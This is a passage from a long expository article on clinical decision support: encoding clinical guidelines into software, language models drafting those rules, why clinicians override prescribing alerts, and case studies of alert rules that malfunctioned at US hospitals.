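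High costs and the need for specialised software held back the earlier formats, according to *Advancing translational research with the Semantic Web*, and hospitals generally couldn't exchange the guidelines they had encoded. Some researchers worked directly on the curly braces problem. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026) describes a tool called KDOM that generates database queries once someone has mapped the items in a GLIF guideline to a hospital's records.

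Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), another HL7 standard, deals with the problem more broadly by giving patient data a common structure. A potassium result has the same fields for its code, value, unit and date at every hospital that uses FHIR properly. An encoder can then write the logic once in CQL, which software translates into a form that computers can run. A third standard, CDS Hooks, lets the record system call the rule at a set moment, such as when a doctor opens a chart. *PathWISE* (2026) calls these three standards the dominant combination for standards-based decision support. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) reports that US national programmes for measuring quality of care have widely adopted CQL.

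Even with FHIR, someone at each hospital still has to do the work inside the braces, mapping local codes and units to the standard ones. Doing this once for all rules instead of once for each rule saves a lot of work, but a mistake in mapping potassium will then affect every rule that uses it. An encoder also can't use FHIR to determine how much weight loss matters.

The SMART guidelines address that question before anyone writes code. Using WHO's Digital Adaptation Kit, a team writes down who will use the guidance, when in their work they will use it, what data they need and what each term means. Scott and colleagues began by trying to write CQL, then decided to produce a plain logical model first, using the kit. Their example covers one moment, when a prescriber starts a patient's first diabetes drug. In *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts*, Shivers,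 Amlung and colleagues (2021) turned WHO recommendations into FHIR specifications and concluded that clinicians would still have to validate them before real use.

### When two people encode the same guideline

*The Guideline Interchange Format* reports an early test of GLIF in which researchers from Columbia, Harvard and Stanford encoded four guidelines. Two people at different institutions encoded each guideline. The encoders found that the format could express what they needed, but their versions showed "substantial variability". With only two encoders per guideline, the test can't separate the effects of the person, the institution and the format. Still, it shows that two competent people can encode the same guideline differently even when the format is expressive enough for it.

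Decades of standardisation have reduced this freedom but not removed it. *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine*, a recent project using FHIR, found that encoders could still represent the same relationship in considerably different ways, even with a detailed guide. The team wrote step-by-step procedures for encoding patient groups and treatments, and expected to need more for new kinds of recommendation. Such procedures can make programs look alike, but two encoders who follow them could still choose different cut-offs for weight loss.

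Scott and colleagues report that many commercial suppliers encode the same guidelines independently, some more faithfully than others, and that some products contain preventable errors as a result. Two hospitals can therefore both say they follow NICE guidelines while their software gives different advice. The problem is worse where experts disagree on how to define the disease, as with sepsis.

People can also disagree about whether a finished rule is faithful to the guideline. Gupta and colleagues showed three clinicians rules for pancreatic and lung cancer, in both code and plain English, and asked them to compare the rules with the original recommendations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement for this kind of task, but the clinicians judged isolated sentences and did not have to decide what "weight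 loss" meant in a real record.

### How long a guideline stays right

An encoding can also be faithful to a guideline that is out of date. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2001), Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues consulted experts and searched for new evidence on 17 US guidelines. They found that thirteen needed updating, seven of them substantially, and estimated that half of such guidelines would be out of date after 5.8 years.

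In *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines*, Martínez García and colleagues (2014) found that 25 of 113 recommendations in four Spanish guidelines needed updating after about four years. If a hospital built 100 rules on similar recommendations and never updated them, about 22 would rest on outdated advice by the fourth year. The true figure would vary by field. MYCIN's antibiotic rules were outdated within five years, while advice on washing hands might last for decades.

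Guideline bodies traditionally revised a whole document every few years. With a "living" guideline, they keep searching for evidence and revise individual recommendations when the evidence changes. Living guidelines became much more common during the COVID-19 pandemic, when advice could change within weeks. Encoders also worked quickly. *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* describes how an experienced PROforma modeller, advised by clinicians, built a set of rules from guidance *BMJ Best Practice* published in March 2020.

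Living guidelines shorten the delay between new evidence and new advice, but they make more work for anyone who has copied the advice into software. A hospital that used to re-encode a document every five years now has to notice small changes at any time and find the rules they affect. This is much easier if every rule has a link to the sentence it came from, as GEM's labels provide.

One proposed remedy is for record systems to subscribe to rules that an outside organisation maintains, an idea Scott and colleagues take from an earlier list of challenges for the field. That would spare hospitals much of the updating. But a hospital's alerts could then change suddenly because of an outside decision, so someone would still need to check each new version against local data.

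### Language models as rule authors

Expert time has always been the main constraint on this work. *PathWISE* cites a European project, CAREPATH, in which clinical experts had to help write 296 rules. Several teams have recently tried having a language model write the first draft.

Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, to encode NICE guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relationships between them, and finally the rules, with six worked examples to imitate. People could inspect and correct the output of each step. Without the examples, the model produced no valid programs.

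The method produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer, and the three clinicians judged most of the translations correct. It produced 56 for lung cancer, but only about 55% of the lung translations were fully correct. All the worked examples came from the pancreatic guideline, and the lung guideline used more varied language. When the model wrote the lung rules in a single step, the figure was about 58%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Breaking up the task therefore didn't clearly make the lung rules more accurate, though it did leave fewer recommendations untranslated.

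The model's most common error was to leave something out, such as the word "urgent" or the disease for which a patient needed surveillance. It also failed to capture the order of steps in a recommendation to do a CT scan before draining the bile duct. Inventions were rare. The only one in the pancreatic rules was "pancreatic protocol CT", where NICE had asked for an ordinary CT. Omissions may be harder for a reviewer to catch than inventions, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

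The team then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient cases. About 89% of the software's recommendations were correct, and it produced 77% of those it should have. Most errors came from the model's conversion of patient descriptions into facts, not from the rules. The software missed the same recommendation in at least seven cases. The cases tested only about 64% of the rules.

Automated checks can catch some errors before a clinician looks. In *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model converts each recommendation into a decision tree and then into a function in the programming language Python. Software checks that the function runs and matches the tree. This would detect a programming error, but it would miss an error in the tree, such as the omission of the word "urgent", because the function would still match. The method also discards recommendations that can't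 be written as a condition and an action, so a high pass rate would apply only to those that can.

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to draft rules from cancer guidelines and other sources. They audited the rules' structure, tested the rules on examples from the guidelines, reviewed them by hand and froze them before the evaluation. Independent clinicians did not validate the rules.

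In one test, the systems had to identify which of nine lung-cancer treatment scenarios fitted a patient. The fixed rules matched the scenario in the treating doctor's plan in 79.9% of cases. A small language model given the same patient facts and the guideline's own criteria matched it in 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding worked examples as well cut the score to 35.4%. The models tested had only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models that drafted the rules, so these results don't show that a frontier model would need the rules. The advantage was also much smaller on a multiple-choice test, where the full system beat the best alternative by less than half a percentage point.

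Poor inputs removed most of the benefit. In a related test, the rules matched the doctor's scenario 67% of the time when a model supplied structured facts and code calculated the cancer's stage, but only 24.7% of the time when they were given a free-text summary and the model's estimate of the stage.

A language model can also propose rules that no guideline contains, if there are data to test them on. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, which builds short checklists in which each item is worth one point. GPT-5 proposes items without seeing individual patients' records. Ordinary code then rejects any item that predicts the outcome poorly or largely duplicates another. A second model call removes items that make no clinical sense, a third assembles a checklist, and code sets the score threshold.

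Across eight prediction tasks, the checklists had an average AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.72 of logistic regression, a standard statistical model that is harder to use at the bedside. When the language model wrote checklists without the checks and feedback, the average fell to 0.59. This drop is strong evidence for testing proposed rules on data, but an AUROC of 0.71 is only moderate accuracy.

One of the checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It gives one point if lung function is at or below 50% of the expected level, another if it is at or below 30%, and further points for a steep decline in lung function and for long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. A patient at 28% therefore qualifies on lung function alone, much as under an older rule with a single cut-off of 30%, but the other items can also identify patients whose lung function is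 still above 30%. A clinician can work this out from the checklist in a minute.

### What explicit rules buy, and what they cost

The main argument for writing out rules is that people can read them. When advice is wrong, a reviewer can look for the step that failed. Lu and colleagues describe a patient whose lung tumour had spread to one lymph node. Another system for the same task missed the node and assigned the wrong stage. Because it had recorded the stage separately from the treatment plan, a reader could see where the mistake began.

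Explicit rules are also consistent, and reviewing them sometimes reveals faults in the guideline as well as in the code. Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE could run draft guidelines through a system like theirs, since a recommendation that translates badly may be vaguely worded. Scott and colleagues go further and propose that a mixed team write the computable version alongside the text. Committees often sketch algorithms while drafting a guideline but don't always publish them in a usable form, so encoders have to reconstruct them from the prose.

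But hospitals and suppliers have to pay for the expert time, the mapping of local data and the upkeep. Language models make the first draft cheaper, but someone still has to answer the twelve questions about the CT scan, and a model may fill in answers without any note in the draft that it has done so. Consistency is also a risk, because a rule with the wrong cut-off will repeat the same mistake for every patient it applies to until someone changes it, whereas a doctor who misreads a recommendation one day may get it right the next.

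## 2000 to 2026: prescribing alerts and why clinicians override them

Many hospitals buy a ready-made library of prescribing rules from a vendor and connect it to computerised order entry, the software in which clinicians write prescriptions. When an order matches a rule, the software shows a warning before the order goes through. It logs each warning and what the clinician did next, so researchers have counted overrides across hundreds of thousands of alerts.

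### How an order sets off a warning

When a clinician orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record. An interaction check pairs the new drug with each drug on the patient's active medication list and looks up each pair in the library. A dose check compares the amount with a permitted range, which may depend on the patient's weight or kidney function. An allergy check compares the drug with the patient's recorded allergies.

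*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the drug interaction alerts at primary care practices in the Boston group Partners HealthCare. A committee had reviewed the group's interaction rules, which numbered about 5,000 and came mostly from commercial sources. For a life-threatening interaction, the prescriber had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. For an interaction likely to cause serious injury, the prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a list, such as "will monitor as recommended". Warnings about milder interactions appeared without interrupting the order.

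Allergy checks also flag drugs that aren't on the patient's allergy list. Topaz, Seger and colleagues describe three kinds of match in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*. In a definite match, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug the clinician is ordering. In a probable match, the ordered drug and the recorded one belong to the same group, like the antibiotics ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin. In a possible match, they belong to different groups that sometimes provoke the same allergy, such as penicillins and cephalosporins. Only 12.2% of the alerts in their study were definite matches.

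### Why rule libraries warn too often

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of 69 articles by Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), reports two main causes of unneeded allergy alerts, broad drug groups and inaccurate allergy lists. These lists often mix true allergies, which involve the immune system, with ordinary side effects. For example, opioid painkillers commonly cause nausea, and if a nurse records the nausea as an allergy, the rule will treat it as one. This kind of input failure is common. In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, a study at two Boston hospitals, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) classed 38.2% of the recorded reactions as side effects.

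Wrong entries also tend to stay on the list. Légat and colleagues cite a study of patients whose records listed a penicillin allergy despite a negative skin test. Of the 55 who came back within a year, 20 had the allergy put back on their record without good reason. Hospital doctors in Boston told Topaz's team that they were reluctant to correct allergy lists because they saw this as the primary care doctor's job. Even a correct entry may be too vague to use. According to *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*, 30% to 50% of entries lack the details a clinician needs to judge the risk.

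Interaction libraries have a different weakness. Listing a pair of drugs takes much less evidence than showing that the pair harms patients. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, pharmacists added a pair to the library even if only one of the two drugs' package inserts warned against it. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that one well-known interaction was among the "very, very few" that researchers have shown to matter.

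A vendor has little reason to shorten its list of drug pairs that trigger warnings, and probably errs towards including more. It can't see the patients, and its customers range from cancer centres to village clinics. It may be blamed or sued if it leaves out a pair that later harms someone, while an unneeded warning interrupts the prescriber, not the vendor.

Serious reactions are also rare, which lowers the PPV of any alert about them. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (2024) reports 18.6 cases of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, per 100,000 exposures to antimicrobial drugs at one hospital. Even if the risk were a hundred times higher among patients who set off an alert, about 98 of every 100 alerts would be for doses that would not have caused anaphylaxis.

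### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts in the 23 studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In the studies that judged the overrides, reviewers (usually pharmacists or doctors) compared them with guidelines and the patient's chart, and found 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, 27% to 87.5% for kidney-related alerts, and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

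The range for interactions is so wide that an average would mean little. Reviewers within a study usually agreed (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), but each team wrote its own criteria and looked at a different set of rules. A pharmacist in one study might have accepted an override that a pharmacist in another would have called dangerous.

The Boston primary care practices had one of the lower override rates. Between 2009 and 2011, their system generated 24,849 alerts about drug interactions likely to cause serious injury, and prescribers accepted 40% of them. The committee had spent years removing unhelpful rules, which may partly explain the lower rate. Slight and colleagues randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or a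 disturbed heart rhythm.

Allergy alerts in Boston fared worse. At one large hospital, clinicians overrode about 50% of them in 1995 and about 80% in 2002. In the later study of 611,192 alerts at two hospitals, the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rules hardly changed over that decade, but doctors saw many more alerts. Opioid allergy alerts alone increased from 10,500 to 55,048 a year, probably in part because doctors were prescribing more opioids.

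Some recent override rates are higher still. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that prescribers at a university hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. The affected patients had an average of 11 alerts each.

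Masud and colleagues then found that in 70% of alerts, the patient had already received the drug. In 52%, the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy, so the hospital's records suggested that the patient could tolerate it. The alert rule didn't use this information, which is a specification gap. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts. The lower figure seems the better starting point, because a patient can develop an allergy to a drug they once took without trouble. However, receiving a drug again doesn't prove that the patient had no reaction to it.

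### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate combines two opposite outcomes: a clinician correctly dismissing a bad alert, and a clinician missing a good one. To separate them, someone has to review a sample of overrides. If O is the number of overrides, A the number of accepted alerts, and p the share of reviewed overrides that were appropriate, then:

- Correct dismissals = O × p
- Missed good alerts = O × (1 − p)

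In the Boston primary care study, clinicians overrode 14,966 of 24,849 alerts. Of the 496 overrides reviewed, 338 (68.1%) were judged appropriate. Applying that rate to all the overrides gives about 10,199 correct dismissals (41% of all alerts) and 4,767 good alerts missed (19%).

The same calculation works for other kinds of alert. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy alerts in which reviewers judged over 96% of overrides appropriate. The kidney figures below come from one of the studies in the 2020 review.

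| Type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate share of overrides | Correct dismissals per 100 alerts | Missed good alerts per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, hospital inpatients (AHRQ PSNet) | 81% | 96% | 78 | 3 |
| Interaction, primary care (Slight and colleagues) | 60% | 68% | 41 | 19 |
| Kidney dosing, outpatients (Poly and colleagues) | 78% | 29% | 23 | 55 |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they missed about 3 good alerts per 100 for allergies and 55 per 100 for kidneys. A hospital should therefore probably remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why clinicians are ignoring the kidney alerts. It would not see this difference if it looked only at override rates.

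A hospital might also want to know what share of its good alerts clinicians miss. For that, it has to review accepted alerts too, because a clinician can be wrong to accept one. If g is the share of accepted alerts that were good:

Share of good alerts missed = O × (1 − p) / (O × (1 − p) + A × g)

Prescribers in Boston accepted 9,883 alerts. If all of those were good, prescribers missed 33% of all good alerts. If only half were, they missed 49%. Slight and colleagues reviewed only overrides, so their data don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

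The estimate of 4,767 missed alerts is also uncertain. It may be too high, because the reviewed overrides came from the heaviest overriders, who may be less careful than their colleagues. But it may be too low, because the reviewers initially accepted an override as appropriate if the drug pair was not among the most dangerous, whether or not the prescriber took the promised precautions. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the charts showed that only 43 of those patients (35.5%) were monitored. Counting every kind of follow-up, prescribers carried out the desired action in 214 of the 496 overrides, so only 43% were sound by that stricter standard.

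The reason a clinician selects when overriding an alert is weak evidence of what they thought or did. In Alabama, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but doctors there told Masud's team informally that they often expected the alert and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

### Making alerts harder to dismiss

If clinicians dismiss alerts carelessly, one remedy is to make dismissal take more effort. Hokkaido University Hospital did this for alerts about drug pairs whose package inserts advised against using them together. To override an alert, the doctor had to contact a hospital pharmacist for that day's password and enter it with a reason.

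Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, examined a year of these alerts. Many of the 1,449 logged alerts were repeats. Some doctors had clicked "cancel" thinking this would dismiss the alert, found that they had cancelled the prescription, and ordered the drugs again. After the researchers merged repeats for the same doctor, patient and drug pair, 170 alerts remained. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 cases and obtained a password to override the alert in the other 111 (65.3%).

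Each override required a conversation with a pharmacist, so they can't all have been careless clicks. A reviewer later checked the patients' records and found no harm from the interactions, but with no incidents among 111 overrides, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many of the 59 cancellations resulted from the password. The stated reasons for overriding were no more informative than elsewhere, since nearly all the doctors chose "others".

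In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a similar barrier on a single drug interaction. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Their "nearly hard stop" blocked the second drug unless the clinician justified it through a deliberately inconvenient process. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial.

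The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians, most of them junior doctors, to the new alert and 986 to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk. The alert said that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by recording that they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

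The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. For the control group, they used the times when the alert would have appeared.

| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts (or moments when one would have appeared) | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (13.5%) |

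The odds of reordering were 88% lower with the nearly hard stop, after adjustment for clinician type and repeated alerts to the same person. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, although the two groups still differed at the end.

But four patients in the alert group didn't get treatment they needed, or got it late. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others had their warfarin delayed, by one day and by three. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered these cases serious enough to stop the trial after about six months. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

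Only 52 patients in the alert group had prescriptions that set off an alert, so the four delays affected about one in thirteen of them, though four is a small number among nearly 2,000 clinicians' prescriptions. The alert's wording may have contributed, because it made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but not for those who urgently needed warfarin, and two of the four patients had their warfarin delayed.

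The main measure was also flawed because it counted abandoning a necessary drug as a success, just like avoiding a dangerous combination. The researchers caught the difference only because they checked separately for delays. They hadn't established how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the trial can't show whether it did more good than harm. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

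### Evidence that alerts prevent errors

Ordinary alerts, which clinicians can dismiss with a click or two, change some prescriptions. Feldstein, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing warfarin medication interaction*, tracked prescribing at a US health care organisation that added alerts about drugs that interact with warfarin. Orders for interacting drugs fell 15%, from 3,294 to 2,804 per 10,000 warfarin patients. A drop this modest implies that clinicians overrode most of the alerts.

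The wider evidence is consistent with this. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 (84.1%) found that alerts improved prescribing. Only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Most of those 56 compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and only 12 of them allowed for seasonal changes. The true success rate is therefore probably closer to that of the trials.

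Few of the studies checked whether better prescribing led to healthier patients. Seven reported better outcomes, including fewer falls and less kidney damage. One found a rise in infections after surgery, though its researchers considered the rate acceptable. The review correctly lists the Philadelphia trial as a success for prescribing, but the trial also shows why counting such successes isn't enough.

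### Ranking and tailoring alerts

A hospital can also try to make its alerts more useful by ranking them by severity, so that a warning about a fatal combination doesn't look like one about mild drowsiness. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two teaching hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and used hard stops for the worst, while the other displayed them all the same way.

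Across 71,350 alerts, clinicians accepted 29% at the hospital with ranking and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, they accepted 100% at the hospital with ranking, where a hard stop left them no choice, and 34% at the other. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence of whether ranking persuades clinicians, because clinicians could override them at both hospitals. They accepted 29% of these alerts with ranking and 10% without. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the researchers didn't assign the ranking at random.

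A severity label alone doesn't seem to be enough. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts this result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts, and were especially likely to override an alert about a drug the patient had already taken. Ranking alerts by severity may work better when it also changes what the clinician has to do, as it did in the hospital with hard stops.

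Tailoring goes further by removing alerts that don't suit the setting. Many drug pairs that would be dangerous at home are safer in intensive care, where staff closely monitor the patient's heart rhythm and blood results. A Dutch trial by Bakker and colleagues tested tailored alerts in nine intensive care units, which switched in random order to receiving alerts only for high-risk combinations. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations after the switch.

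This is the strongest evidence here that showing fewer alerts can make patients safer. Five of the nine units already had interaction alerts, so the change shortened their list. The other four got alerts for the first time, so the overall figure of 12% combines the two effects.

### Fatigue or good judgement

Most of this research attributes high override rates to alert fatigue, which Légat and colleagues say may spread from one type of alert to others. The rival explanation is that clinicians ignore alerts because most aren't worth reading. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read an alert properly, and one alert in 100 should change the prescription. The clinician then spends about 17 minutes reading for each useful warning. Skipping the alerts might be a reasonable use of a busy doctor's time, unless the useful one is about a fatal interaction. The same calculation applies to people who approve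 an AI agent's actions one prompt at a time.

Some of the Boston data fit this second explanation. Clinicians overrode 89.1% of allergy alerts when the drug was in the same group as the allergen, but 74.6% when it was an exact match. They must have read at least some of the alerts to make that distinction. They also overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeats. Fatigue could explain the higher rate for repeats, but a doctor who has already decided that a patient can take morphine also has no reason to decide again the next day.

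The Alabama data look much more like habit. Prescribers overrode 98.7% of exact matches and 99% of matches within a drug class. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. The override rate was 98.9% when the patient had taken the drug before and 98.8% when they hadn't. A doctor weighing each alert would surely treat those patients differently. Masud and colleagues raise the possibility of "automatism", in which overriding becomes a reflex. But a doctor who had sensibly concluded that allergy alerts as a whole were useless would produce the same override rates.

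Prescribers in the Boston primary care practices overrode many good alerts even after the committee had removed many bad ones, so bad alerts can't fully explain the overrides. Fatigue alone doesn't fit all the evidence either. In the electronic prescribing study, clinicians who wrote more prescriptions accepted fewer alerts, as fatigue would predict, but those who had used the system longer accepted slightly more.

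The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Clinicians learn, correctly, that a type of alert is usually wrong, and then stop looking for the exceptions. Their good judgement would then turn into something close to fatigue. This can be dangerous. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

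The two explanations call for different fixes. If the number of alerts wears clinicians down, removing almost any of them should help clinicians notice the rest. If the alerts carry too little information, a hospital has to remove the bad ones, and halving the total at random would achieve nothing. Researchers could test this by showing clinicians the same good alerts among either many or few useless ones, with the number assigned at random. The studies of ranking and tailoring don't answer the question because they changed both the quality of the alerts and how many interrupted the clinician. Until someone runs such a test, removing the alerts that reviewers find useless is the safer choice, because it should help under either explanation.

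## 2009 to 2025: rules that misread their inputs, went stale or fell silent

Overridden alerts appear in a hospital's logs, but a rule that fails to fire leaves no entry, and the clinician sees nothing unusual. When a team at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston searched for published reports of malfunctioning rules, it found only two, both more than 20 years old.

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) then described four malfunctions at their own hospital. They defined a malfunction as any case where decision support doesn't work as its designers intended or expected. Because the hospital had written its own outpatient record system, the team could read the source code, interview the programmers and retrieve old backups.

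### Four malfunctions in Boston

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive. The hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a yearly thyroid test, and its rule amounted to this:

> IF the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year AND has had no thyroid test in the past year, THEN suggest one.

The record system identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. This made no difference for a year, because the rule still worked for patients already on amiodarone, whose records kept the old code, and new patients didn't yet qualify for the reminder. The number of alerts then began to fall gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

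Wright found the fault by luck in February 2013, while demonstrating the system to other researchers. The alert failed to appear for several test patients who had taken amiodarone for more than a year and never had a thyroid test. The team corrected the rule the next day. While the fault lasted, the alert fired 23,519 times, about 9,774 (29%) fewer than the team would have expected.

The team then plotted the daily firings of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. The reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stood out immediately because it had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and the hospital had a reminder for each of several ages.

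It took some detective work to find out why. Staff were supposed to record every rule change in a separate database, which showed no edits to this rule since 2006. The software also kept an automatic log, which showed several edits at about the right times, but a bug made it impossible to reconstruct their order. The team finally had old backup tapes restored and compared the versions of the rule. At some point it had become:

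> IF the child is 23 to 29 months old AND has no lead result from the past six months AND the child's sex is [blank] AND the child's smoking status is [blank], THEN suggest a lead test.

Whoever added the last two conditions left their values blank. The software treated each blank condition as false, so the rule could never fire. Wright and colleagues suspect that a staff member meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake. Any testing would then have covered the intended rule instead.

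The reminder did not work for 850 days, and the team estimated that 176,708 alerts failed to fire, about 208 a day. Someone eventually deleted the stray conditions, again without recording the change, so the alert was back in operation before the researchers learned that it had stopped.

The other two malfunctions produced unwanted alerts. In one, programmers tidied the reminder code during a software upgrade so that variables with the same name in different routines wouldn't clash. They didn't intend to change what the reminders did, but the system produced 1,240,017 alerts when the team would have expected 380,835. It recommended a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy. Users complained at once, and the hospital fixed the problem within days.

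The last case involved a reminder to prescribe aspirin or another antiplatelet drug, which helps prevent blood clots, to patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one. The rule relied on a separate drug-classification service to identify antiplatelets. After a reboot, a database fault caused the service to return an empty list, so the rule counted every patient as not taking one, and the alert appeared even for people on aspirin. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, compared with an expected 24,751. Users reported this almost immediately too, but staff took weeks to trace it because there was nothing wrong with the rule itself.

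### Estimating alerts that never appeared

Nobody can count missing alerts directly, so Wright and colleagues estimated them from how each alert had behaved when it worked. They used a linear model, which for any given day has the form:

Expected alerts = a + b × date + c × weekend

Here "date" is the number of days since the start of the data, and "weekend" is 1 on a Saturday or Sunday and 0 otherwise. The b term allows for the usual growth in alerts over the years, and the c term for the much lower number at weekends. The calculation then goes as follows:

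1. Set aside the days when the alert was malfunctioning.
2. Find the values of a, b and c that best fit the remaining days, both before and after the fault.
3. Use them to predict the number of alerts for each day of the malfunction, and add up the predictions.
4. Subtract the number of alerts that actually fired. A positive result means missing alerts, and a negative one means excess alerts.

Suppose an alert fired about 100 times each weekday before a fault and 120 times after it. The model would predict about 110 alerts for a weekday halfway through the fault. If the log shows 80, about 30 expected alerts did not fire that day.

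The method is simple and seems reasonable for a fault lasting a few days. It is less reliable over 850 days, because the hospital might have opened a clinic or changed its screening habits, and a straight line can't reflect such changes. A figure like 176,708 is therefore less exact than it looks, although the alert certainly stopped.

The figures also count alerts rather than patients. The lead reminder reappeared whenever a new user opened a child's chart or someone changed it, so one visit could produce several alerts. A missing alert didn't necessarily mean a missed test, because many paediatricians would have ordered the test without a reminder. Given how often clinicians override alerts, some would have dismissed the reminder if it had appeared.

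### Sixty-eight malfunctions at 14 sites

The Boston hospital had written its own software, while most US hospitals buy theirs, so these cases might have been peculiar to it. To check, the team surveyed a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw one or more a year. Eighteen blamed software upgrades and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident. People who had seen malfunctions were probably more likely to answer, so the 93% is a poor estimate for hospitals in general, but the survey does show that the problem wasn't confined to Boston.

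In a larger study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) collected cases from 14 US sites, most of which used commercial record systems. They conducted 92 interviews at five health care organisations and invited reports through an online form. To find unknown faults, they also examined alert counts from four organisations and the comments that users at another site typed when overriding alerts. They gathered 82 cases, excluded 14 that lacked detail or were unrelated to decision support, and sorted the remaining 68 by cause.

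| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Build error (good design, built wrongly) | 14 | An analyst mistyped the lowest age for a chlamydia reminder, so it appeared for girls who were too young |
| Conceptualization error (flawed design) | 11 | A rule about heparins omitted the low-molecular-weight kind |
| New code missing from the rule | 10 | A reminder to check blood levels of carbamazepine did not cover a newly approved brand |
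| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambled diagnosis codes |
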